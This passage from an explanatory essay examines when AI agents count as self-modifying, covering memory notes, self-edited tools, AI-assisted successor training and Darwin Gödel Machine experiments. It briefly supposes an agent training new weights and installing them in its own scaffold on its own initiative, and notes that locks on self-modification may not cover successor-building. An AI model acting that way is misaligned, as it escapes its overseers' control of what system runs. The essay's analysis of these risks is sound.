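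Text in the context does not meet the persistence requirement. After the agent reads that the shop calculates tax in two places, it acts differently for the rest of the session. The scaffold then discards the text, so the next session starts without it.

Two surveys from the summer of 2026 give formal definitions that draw this line in different places. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (*θ*, *Σ*), where *θ* is the weights and *Σ* is the scaffold, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They keep the temporary contents of a session in a separate variable, *X*, and don't count a change to *X* as self-improvement. Their historical chapter is not entirely consistent with this, since it describes an agent that revises its plans during a task as a case of "short-horizon self-improvement". Zhou and colleagues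 count a change even if the agent reuses it only later in the same task. If an agent writes a search tool during a long repair, uses it repeatedly and then deletes it, the agent has evolved by their definition but has not modified itself by the persistence test.

Zhou and colleagues are stricter about results. They call an agent self-evolving only if the change makes it better at later work, and they want a fair comparison with the agent as it was before. They define the expected gain as

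Δ*J* = E[*s*(new agent, *q*; *B*) − *s*(old agent, *q*; *B*)]

where *q* is a task, *B* is a budget that both agents share, *s* is the score, and E is an average over tasks and repeated runs. If the old agent fixes 52 of 100 bugs and the new one fixes 55 with the same budget, the measured gain is 0.03. The bugs should be ones that played no part in producing the change. Otherwise, the new agent might only have become familiar with the test.

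Ren and colleagues also describe capability gains as the purpose of self-improvement, but their formal definition requires only a lasting change that comes from the agent's own activity. Self-modification shouldn't require a gain either. An agent that damages its own tools has still modified itself, and anyone responsible for its safety would want to know about the damage.

### Training on the agent's own attempts

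In reinforcement learning, a common way to train coding models, the model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Suppose the model tries to fix the tax bug ten times and three of the fixes pass the shop's tests. The optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the weights, then makes the outputs in the three successful attempts more probable and those in the other seven less probable. The weights stay changed, so the model will do later tasks differently.

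The change meets the criteria of persistence and effect but not authorship, because the model didn't decide how its weights would be adjusted. The model produced the attempts, but people chose the tasks and wrote the scoring program, the rule for adjusting the weights and the schedule.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless count such training as self-improvement, because the agent's own behaviour generated the data. They say the agent induces the change "indirectly", and reserve "direct self-modification" for cases in which its actions edit the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues likewise include methods that train weights on feedback from coding. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "self-evolving" in a paper's title whether the system decided anything about its own evolution.

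Ren and colleagues apply a stricter standard in their historical chapter. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its play based on its results, but its learning procedure stayed fixed, so they class it as an advanced learning system rather than a fully self-improving one. Most reinforcement learning of current models would also fail this standard. A change to the weights can pass the authorship test if the model picks its own training data and starts the training itself, as models have done in some recent weight-editing experiments.

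### Notes for tomorrow and a new editing tool

At the end of the tax job, the agent might write "In this project, start the test database before running the tests" in a notes file. If the scaffold loads that file tomorrow, the note passes all three tests because it outlasts the task, it alters later work, and the model decided to write it. No code or weights have changed, and the scaffold treats the file only as data, but the interpreter in a ZX81 also treated a BASIC program as data.

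A note that no later session reads doesn't meet the requirement of effect, because it doesn't change what the agent does. Zhou and colleagues also say that storage alone is insufficient, and they give a way to measure the effect by comparing how probable each action is before and after the change at the same point in a task. Suppose that, without the note, the agent would run the tests with probability 0.5, edit a file with probability 0.4 and ask the user a question with probability 0.1. With the note, it starts the database first with probability 0.6, and the other three probabilities fall to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Adding the sizes of the four differences (0.6, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05) and halving the total gives 0.6. The result is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed and 1 if the agent now does only things it would never have done before.

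A large number of changes doesn't mean the agent has improved. CTIM-Rover, an agent that kept memories from earlier repairs, did no better than the agent it was based on. According to Zhou and colleagues, its developers thought irrelevant memories had probably distracted it.

Some note-taking is harder to classify. If developers programmed the scaffold to save a summary after every session, the model determines what the summary says but not whether one is saved. This note-taking meets the authorship condition if the scaffold is part of the system, as it is for Ren and colleagues. Someone who counts only the model as the system would say that the system's surroundings were modified.

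An agent that rewrites its own editing tool is a clearer case. Suppose the tool inserts text at a given line number, and the agent keeps putting code in the wrong place because each insertion shifts the lines below it. The agent changes the tool to search for the surrounding text instead, and saves the new version where the scaffold will load it next time. This is close to what programmers did in the 1940s, since the system has changed instructions it will later run. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that edits its own code, works by making changes of this kind.

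The same edit would be ordinary work if the tool belonged to a customer. Zhou and colleagues classify the work of AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, as task solving because it improves a program that solves a task, even when the program gets much better. The distinction is less clear when companies use a coding agent to develop that same agent. A patch to the agent's source code is a product while it is in the repository and becomes a change to the agent once the agent runs it.

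Often a person has to approve the patch first, which Zhou and colleagues allow for in their account of self-evolving agents. On the authorship test, such a change is at most a partial case of self-modification, because the agent proposed and made it but a person shared in the choice.

An agent can also change how it changes itself. If it saves the routine it used to repair the editing tool, it can use that routine on other tools and later improve the routine itself. Ren and colleagues call this the loop in which "the improver evolves together with the system it improves". Their historical model for it is the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward.

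### Writing the training code for a successor

Now suppose the company that made the agent's model uses the agent to train the next one. The agent writes the training program, chooses the mix of training data and starts the run. Weeks later, the run produces a new file of weights. The old file is unchanged, so the old model could go on repairing online shops exactly as before, alongside the new one.

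The agent chose and did the work, and the results last, but the work does not meet the effect criterion because it does not affect the agent's own later tasks. The agent has built a successor, which is a separate, later system. In both surveys, the training code is not in the formula for an agent but belongs to the rule that updates the agent, which they write as a separate operator, *U*.

The distinction is less clear when the company puts the new weights into the old scaffold. Customers then use a product with the same name but a different model, and the earlier version wrote some of the code that helped produce the change. If people decide to make the swap, the change still fails the authorship test. If the agent trained the new weights and installed them in its own scaffold on its own initiative, that would be self-modification on a very large scale.

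AI companies already use their models to help build successors. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. The best public figures on how much models contribute come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. By "leads", Anthropic means that Claude can do most of the work on a task from start to finish after a general instruction, with people supervising (Associated Press, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026).

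IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow categories. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy. No work was rated fully autonomous, and more than 90 per cent was at least collaborative. In February, Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work.

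A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is striking, but Anthropic used its own model to judge how much work its model had done. The figure also measures how the company divides up its work rather than how much faster the work goes.

Between August and October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

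The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

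METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate would be 1.2 without it. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

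Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and METR states that most of the evidence it found most informative was redacted. It seems fairly certain that there is a speed-up, since even the lowest estimate is above 1, but its size is uncertain.

### Is there a "self" in recursive self-improvement?

People often call this process recursive self-improvement, a name now used both for machines that design better machines and for machines that improve themselves. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", had in mind a "seed AI" that improves itself and then uses the improvement to improve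 itself again.

Companies don't agree on a definition of recursive self-improvement either. The Associated Press found that some apply the term to any feedback from AI into model development, while others require AI to do the work with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which meets the broad definition. Anthropic had not met the narrow one as of August 2026, when none of the work measured there was fully autonomous.

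Those who think "self" is the right word look at the line of models as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems building "the next version of themselves", and an earlier Anthropic essay is titled *When AI builds itself*. People likewise say that a phone has "updated itself" even if a new program completely replaced the old one. Those who hold this view focus on the loop, in which each model helps make a better one that takes over the job and does the next round faster. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's findings in this light and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement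 less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. A loop can improve something only if it has a signal that separates better from worse, and in his view current models can't supply equally good signals for every layer of their own design. People still supply many of those signals. He also objects that METR's evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, and that progress on those tasks may not carry over to the rest of research.

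Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from summer 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the scientists graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the rest. They didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

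The experiment measured how well those agents did research without help, and later agents may do better. It can't settle whether the process has a self, because even an agent that did flawless research and trained a brilliant successor would not have changed its own weights. Salvaggio's question is also little comfort to people who fear rapid progress, because the loop Aguirre describes could run just as fast through a series of separate systems. CSET found no consensus among experts on whether progress will accelerate or level off, and warned that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works.

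*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI R&D automation", which avoids the question of whether building a successor counts as self-modification. The term fits what Anthropic measured better than "recursive self-improvement" does, since people still supervise the work and the models produce successors. The wording matters in practice because a rule against self-modification might not cover successors. Even if a company completely locked a model's weights and scaffold, the model could still write the training code for the next one, which is why some proposed safeguards limit the building of successors separately.

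## What can an AI system learn and do while its weights stay fixed?

Most AI agents run on a frozen model, whose weights don't change while it is in use. Such a model can still learn in a limited sense, because its behaviour also depends on the signals passing through the network. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent neural network, in which some outputs feed back in as inputs, can approximate most of the learning algorithms then in use while its own weights stay fixed. These include algorithms that work by changing weights.

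To see how, take a learner with one adjustable weight *w*, which predicts an output by multiplying its input *x* by *w*. After each example it applies the rule

new *w* = *w* + 0.5 × (correct answer − *wx*) × *x*

If the correct answer is always three times the input and every input is 1, *w* goes from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and so on towards 3. In an ordinary network, a training program does this arithmetic and overwrites the weight.

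In the fixed-weight version, *w* is the activity of a unit whose output returns to its own input through a connection of weight 1, so the unit keeps its value from one step to the next. The network receives the correct answer as an extra input. Other units calculate the error, multiply it by *x* and by 0.5, and add the result to the unit's activity. This activity goes through the same values as before and stores what the network has learned. The weights, including the 1 on the loop and the 0.5, encode the learning rule and never change.

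Younger, Conwell and Cotter built four networks on this plan in *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (1999). The weights of two of them encoded backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. All four learned new functions without any weight changes. They tolerated errors in most weights, but the loops that stored information had to be accurate to within 0.5 per cent. A loop that multiplies its value by 0.995 instead of 1 at each step loses about 39 per cent of that value in 100 steps. Resetting a network's activity also erases everything it has learned.

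The theorem resembles the interpreter argument, in which a fixed program treats a changing one as data. The theorem shows that a network with fixed weights can learn, but someone still has to find weights that encode a good learning rule.

### A universal machine made from a frozen model

A language model's text can serve as its memory, because each token it outputs becomes part of its next input. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) prove in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that this is enough to make a frozen model a universal machine, provided the text can grow without limit.

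They compare the model with a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the version used here reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Suppose the rules include *ab* → *c* and *bd* → *ef*. Starting from *abd*, the system adds *c* and deletes *a*, leaving *bdc*. Then it adds *ef* and deletes *b*, leaving *dcef*.

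A rule that outputs the first symbol it reads moves that symbol to the back of the string. By repeating this, the system can bring any stored symbol back to the front. Rules that output one symbol keep the string the same length, and rules that output two make it longer, so the memory can grow. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses these facts to translate any Turing machine into a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time.

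Lewandowski and colleagues started from a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Its translation has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, only 14 of which have two outputs. They put all the rules into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every input. An automated search improved the prompt's wording by trial and error, using the rules the model had got wrong. At each step, a short program outside the model gives the model the prompt and the next two symbols, adds the model's answer to the string and moves forward by one symbol.

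With randomness switched off, a frozen Llama 4 model gave the right output for all 1,857 rules. This finite check covers computations of any length, because the model's input never contains more than the prompt and one pair of symbols.

The model only has to look up a pair in a list and write out the answer. Lewandowski and colleagues found that even untrained networks can do this. They kept the weights of small random networks fixed and trained two other networks around them, an encoder that turned each of the Lag system's symbols into an input for the random network and a decoder that turned its outputs back into symbols. They tried three network designs with 30 sets of random weights. Once the networks were 64 units wide, every run ended with all the rules correct. Random weights contain no information about the rules, so that information must have come from training the encoder and decoder.

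A random network and Llama 4 are both universal, but only Llama 4 can answer a question in English, so universality can't explain why some models are more capable than others. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want.

They also argue that any failure at a computable task is in principle a failure to find the right prompt, because a suitable prompt must exist. But knowing this doesn't help anyone find the prompt. The Lag system would also be very slow, because it needs about 1,000 calls to the model to get back to a symbol that has just moved to the end of a 1,000-symbol string.

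### How much the surrounding program matters

A real model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) proves that the power of a system with a frozen model depends heavily on what the surrounding program does when the text outgrows this window.

Coding agents often replace the older part of a long session with a summary. If the context window and the summary both have a maximum length, the system has a fixed amount of memory, however long its input is. It therefore can't do some simple tasks for inputs of every length, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. Suppose a summary can hold ten binary digits. There are 1,024 possible summaries but 2,048 strings of eleven binary digits, so at least two strings must get the same summary. The system then can't tell which of them it read, so it can't check whether the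 rest of the input mirrors it.

If the program instead keeps the whole text and adds one token to the end for each token it removes from the front, the memory grows in proportion to the input. A store that the model can read and write without limit makes the system universal. A tool that runs Python programs does too, regardless of the model, as Cui and colleagues note. They add that universality does not show that a model can learn a solution or use it reliably.

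### Learning a made-up language from eight lines

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text it is given, while its weights stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares the examples in a prompt to temporary training data. As the network processes these examples, only its internal activity changes, much as it does in Cotter and Conwell's loops.

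Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested this with made-up words. One prompt gives these examples:

| Meaning | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The answer is *wug-or-nak*, since *-or* means big and *-nak* means many. A model that copies the most similar example, *zud-or-um*, will produce *wug-or-um* instead. The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have stored the answer in its weights.

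Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the right answer, six preferred the copied one and three were in between. Size alone didn't determine the result. Pythia-12B, with 12 billion weights, copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many, combined the endings correctly. Yang and colleagues then stopped each model from reading particular words when it answered. For the models that copied, hiding the *-um* in the closest example had the largest effect, while for those that answered correctly, it was hiding the word "many" in the question.

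Researchers understand part of how in-context learning works. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from random processes in which the next symbol depended only on the current one. They varied the number of processes and traced which connections the trained networks used.

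A network trained on many processes developed an "induction head", which works in two steps. In the sequence A B C A B D A, for example, the network's first layer attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it. The second layer finds the symbols whose record matches the current symbol, A. Both are B, so it predicts B. This also works for processes the network wasn't trained on. A network trained on only a few processes instead stored their probabilities in its weights and used the text to identify which process had produced it, so it failed on new processes.

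Full-sized models use more than induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off parts of 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on "function vector" heads, which encode the task as a whole. Many of these began as induction heads earlier in training. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still calls how this learning works an open question.

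There is also a mathematical link to changing weights. Suppose a grid of weights *W* receives the vector *a* when the model reads a question alone, and *a*′ when it reads the question after some examples. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the examples have exactly the same effect as adding

Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

to the weights and leaving the examples out. With single numbers in place of grids and vectors, let *W* be 2, *a* be 3 and *a*′ be 4.5. The model with the examples calculates 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives Δ*W* = 2 × 1.5 × 3 / 9 = 1, and (2 + 1) × 3 is also 9. For a full grid, Δ*W* has the form of the thinnest possible low-rank adapter, one column multiplied by one row.

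The computer reaches the same result by a different calculation, without carrying out this update. The equivalent update changes with each token of the question and lasts only while the examples are in the context.

A frozen model's ability to learn also comes from earlier changes to its weights. Yang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2-7B during training. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested meaning began to influence the model's answers more than the closest example did. The model chose the right answer more often than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write the correct form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model to ignore the endings it had been copying, but it still couldn't produce the right answer. Training on documents that defined endings and then asked about them did teach models to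 produce it.

By early 2026, models could learn from difficult new texts in context, but not reliably. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long texts containing knowledge that couldn't have been in the models' training data, such as the legal system of an invented country. In February 2026, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. A model without the texts solved fewer than 1 per cent, so nearly all of the successes came from learning in context. Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from models ignoring information in the text. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) reported that twelve methods for helping models use these texts gave only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt.

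### Notes from earlier work

Most of what a model learns in context disappears with the context, but the scaffold can save some of it. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a relevant skill from an external memory, uses a frozen model to carry it out, and then revises the stored skill based on the result. An agent that does this on its own initiative is modifying itself, even though its weights stay fixed.

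*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much such a memory helps. Its agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, with another model playing the customer. The agents could search about 700 policy documents throughout. They attempted each task four times, each time in a new conversation, and a program checked whether the bank's database ended up correct.

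After each conversation, an agent with a memory wrote itself a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one version it found out only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also saw the correct actions after a failure. Finally, two models read each other's rules without adding any new ones.

| Frozen model | What it could learn from | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once |
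|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | nothing | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | corrections after failures | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's rules | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | nothing | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | corrections after failures | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's rules | 31.4% | 46 |

These gains are large given that no weights changed, and the weaker model's notes even helped the stronger one. But the agents repeated the same tasks, with only the conversation varying, and the biggest gains came after someone had supplied the answers. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once.

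By the time an agent reached the later tasks, its memory held rules from most of the earlier ones, but its first attempt at each later task was no better than that of an agent with no memory. The rules helped with situations the agent had met before but hardly at all with new ones. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the benchmark depends on a different rule. They say their experiment doesn't measure whether the agents can handle new types of task.

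The simplest method, leaving past work in the context, can beat more elaborate memory systems. Continual Learning Bench, a 2026 benchmark from Snorkel AI, gives agents related tasks in sequence. GPT-5.4 scored 0.189 on it with plain in-context learning and 0.148 with Mem0, a dedicated memory system, at almost the same cost. With a notepad it scored 0.104.

### The case for putting experience into the weights

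Researchers in continual learning, the study of how models can keep acquiring skills without losing old ones, think that notes and long contexts aren't enough. One reason they give is that the context is finite. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) points out that larger windows don't guarantee reliable memory, because models can overlook distant information and do worse as the text grows.

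Summarising makes room, but each summary loses some information. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that after three rounds of summarising, a system retained only 36.8 per cent of its knowledge. If each round loses the same share, about 28 per cent, less than 14 per cent would remain after six rounds. A second system, which turned the facts into practice conversations and trained a low-rank adapter on them, retained 80.4 per cent. This is good evidence against repeated summarising, but not against external memory in general, because an agent that saved the original facts in a file could look them up again after any number of summaries.

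Rereading notes also takes money and time. An agent that loads 20,000 tokens of notes into each of 500 daily model calls processes 10 million tokens of notes a day, while knowledge in the weights adds nothing to the prompt. Retrieval reduces this total by loading only the notes that seem relevant. Training is expensive too, and Tablan and colleagues argue that many organisations can't afford it. Every update needs computing equipment and a new round of safety tests, and may damage skills the model already has.

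The most fundamental objection is that an agent with fixed weights remains a novice however many notes it collects. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make this argument in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, comparing such an agent to a person who has written a lesson in a diary but not absorbed it. The diary helps only if the person opens it and recognises that the lesson applies. Novices in physics, for example, sort problems by surface features, such as whether there is a slope, while experts sort them by principle, such as conservation of energy.

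They support this with a theorem about combining known things in new ways. Suppose a company has *k* components and a rule that determines how to connect any two of them. There are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. An agent has stored the right answer for *n* pairs. On any other pair, the frozen model looks at some stored examples and gets the answer right with probability at most *α*. Its overall accuracy is then at most

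*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*)*α*

With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs. If *α* is 0.6 and the company wants 90 per cent accuracy, the agent needs at least 3,713 stored examples, or three-quarters of all the pairs. With 1,000 components it needs about 375,000. If a learner puts the rule into its weights instead, the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is, and for a simple enough rule it stays the same however many components there are.

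The result depends on *α* staying below the target. If the frozen model can work out the rule from a few examples, or can follow the rule when someone writes it in its notes, *α* might rise to 0.95 and the agent would need no stored answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem then no longer separates the two methods. The theorem also assumes a learner suited to the rule, and they don't show that training a large language model on a few examples would provide one. Frozen models differ in whether they can work out a rule from examples. In the made-up-word test, some worked out the missing combination from the prompt and others only copied.

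Experiments have given mixed results on whether changing a system's weights works better than leaving them fixed. Yao and colleagues found in 2026 that agents did better when their reflections on past work were stored in their weights instead of an external store, and that the advantage was larger on types of question the agents hadn't practised. Mosbach and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning and in-context learning generalised about equally well when both used the same model and data.

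*Externalise the Memory* (October 2026) found that an agent acting in an environment succeeded 23 percentage points more often when it retrieved its memories than when it had the lessons of those memories trained into its weights. The researchers had registered this main comparison in advance, and they expected the memory to add little once its lessons were in the weights. In a further comparison, which they hadn't registered as a main test, adding retrieval to an agent without changing its weights raised its success rate by 34 points. These results count against the training method they used, but a better method might do more.

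Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers choose to measure. *Cortex* (2026) defines a "context gap" as the benefit a model gets from a text and loses once the text is gone. Its tests don't allow a system to keep old texts, so only a system that changes its weights can do well on them. That is a fair way to measure learning in weights, but a working agent can usually keep its files. The gap matters for such an agent when the agent fails to find the right note or when a skill is hard to put into words.

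Even if lasting skill requires new weights, the company that made the model can update them without the system modifying itself. The company can collect its agents' experience, retrain the model and release a new version, as companies already do. Xu and colleagues favour a combination in which the system uses retrieval for everyday work, and a separate, closely checked process occasionally moves selected lessons into the weights.

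Xu and colleagues also propose an experiment that could decide the question for a given field. Four agents with the same starting model would work for many sessions on tasks that involve each concept separately. One would retrieve past examples, another would retrieve written rules, a third would train its weights, and the fourth would combine retrieval with training. All four, given the same experience and computing budget, would then face new combinations of the concepts. If the agents with fixed weights consistently kept up with those that trained, Xu and colleagues would give up their claim about performance in that field. They hadn't run the experiment on a leading model.

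## Do agents become more capable when they can rewrite their own code?

A fixed program can do anything a self-modifying program can with at most a constant-factor overhead, but someone has to find the fixed program first. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether AI agents with frozen models can find better versions of themselves by editing their own scaffolds.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and stores every version that still works. The agent tests each change after making it, unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which needs a proof beforehand.

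### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts with one simple agent, which has a frozen model and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other can display a file or overwrite it completely. This agent is the first entry in an archive. Each round then adds at most one new agent:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It then describes one general improvement.
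3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code.
5. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The program discards the others.

The program favours parents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

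1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12 × 1, or 0.12. The program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent because nobody knows yet what its children will be like.

These changes only partly pass the authorship test for self-modification. The agent writes the new code, but o1 selects what to improve. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. They see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't diagnose its own failures. The agent also can't edit the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

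### From 20 to 50 per cent

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a task if its fix passes hidden tests. Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on a subset of SWE-bench, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on all of Polyglot. The final score was 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that had guided the search, so part of the gain there didn't carry over to other tasks.

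The improvements were ordinary software engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text, so it no longer had to overwrite the whole file to make a small correction. Later versions attempted each task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. The scores rose unevenly. In rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, a new agent scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent.

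Because o1 had access to the hidden tests when it proposed changes, the scaffold might have accumulated answers to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked the code and found no sign of this. They also tested the agents on tasks not used in their development. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

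The new scaffold also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

These scores are from 2025 and came from models that are now old. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) points out that SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably separates the leading systems. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a starting agent that solved 68.3 per cent of a 60-task sample before modifying anything, and evolved agents, the best of which solve more than 90 per cent of Polyglot.

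### Who makes the changes, and what happens to the old versions

Any process that tries 80 changes and keeps the best result is likely to find some improvement, so a rising score doesn't by itself show that self-modification helped. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran versions of the system with one part removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
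| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third version, the program still picks a parent from the archive, but the starting agent always edits the parent's code. The children can get better at coding, but they never edit an agent. Comparing this version with the full system shows how much is gained when better agents make better changes. That feedback added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. With the starting agent making every edit, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on agents editing themselves.

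In the version without an archive, every agent edits itself, and its child replaces it as long as the child can still edit code. A bad change then stays in place, and the damaged agent has to make the next change. Without earlier versions to return to, self-modification was almost useless, and the system gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. It also did much worse when it always built on the current best agent.

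There is some direct evidence that agents broke their own code less often as they became better programmers. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every change.

The size of the effect is less certain. On Polyglot, 10 points is a difference of five tasks. Three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper gives only one score for each of the reduced versions. The comparison also matches the number of rounds but not the cost. The full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. The better agents were also more expensive to run, partly because they attempted tasks several times. The improvement might be smaller if the old and new agents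 had the same budget.

A more basic limitation is that the fixed modifier was a very simple agent with two crude tools. The experiment shows that an improving modifier beats a poor one that never changes. Testing whether self-modification is necessary would require comparing the improving modifier with a fixed one that is already good, such as a commercial coding agent.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

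The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at changing itself because its tasks and its self-modification both involve coding. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tries to remove this limitation by making more of the system editable.

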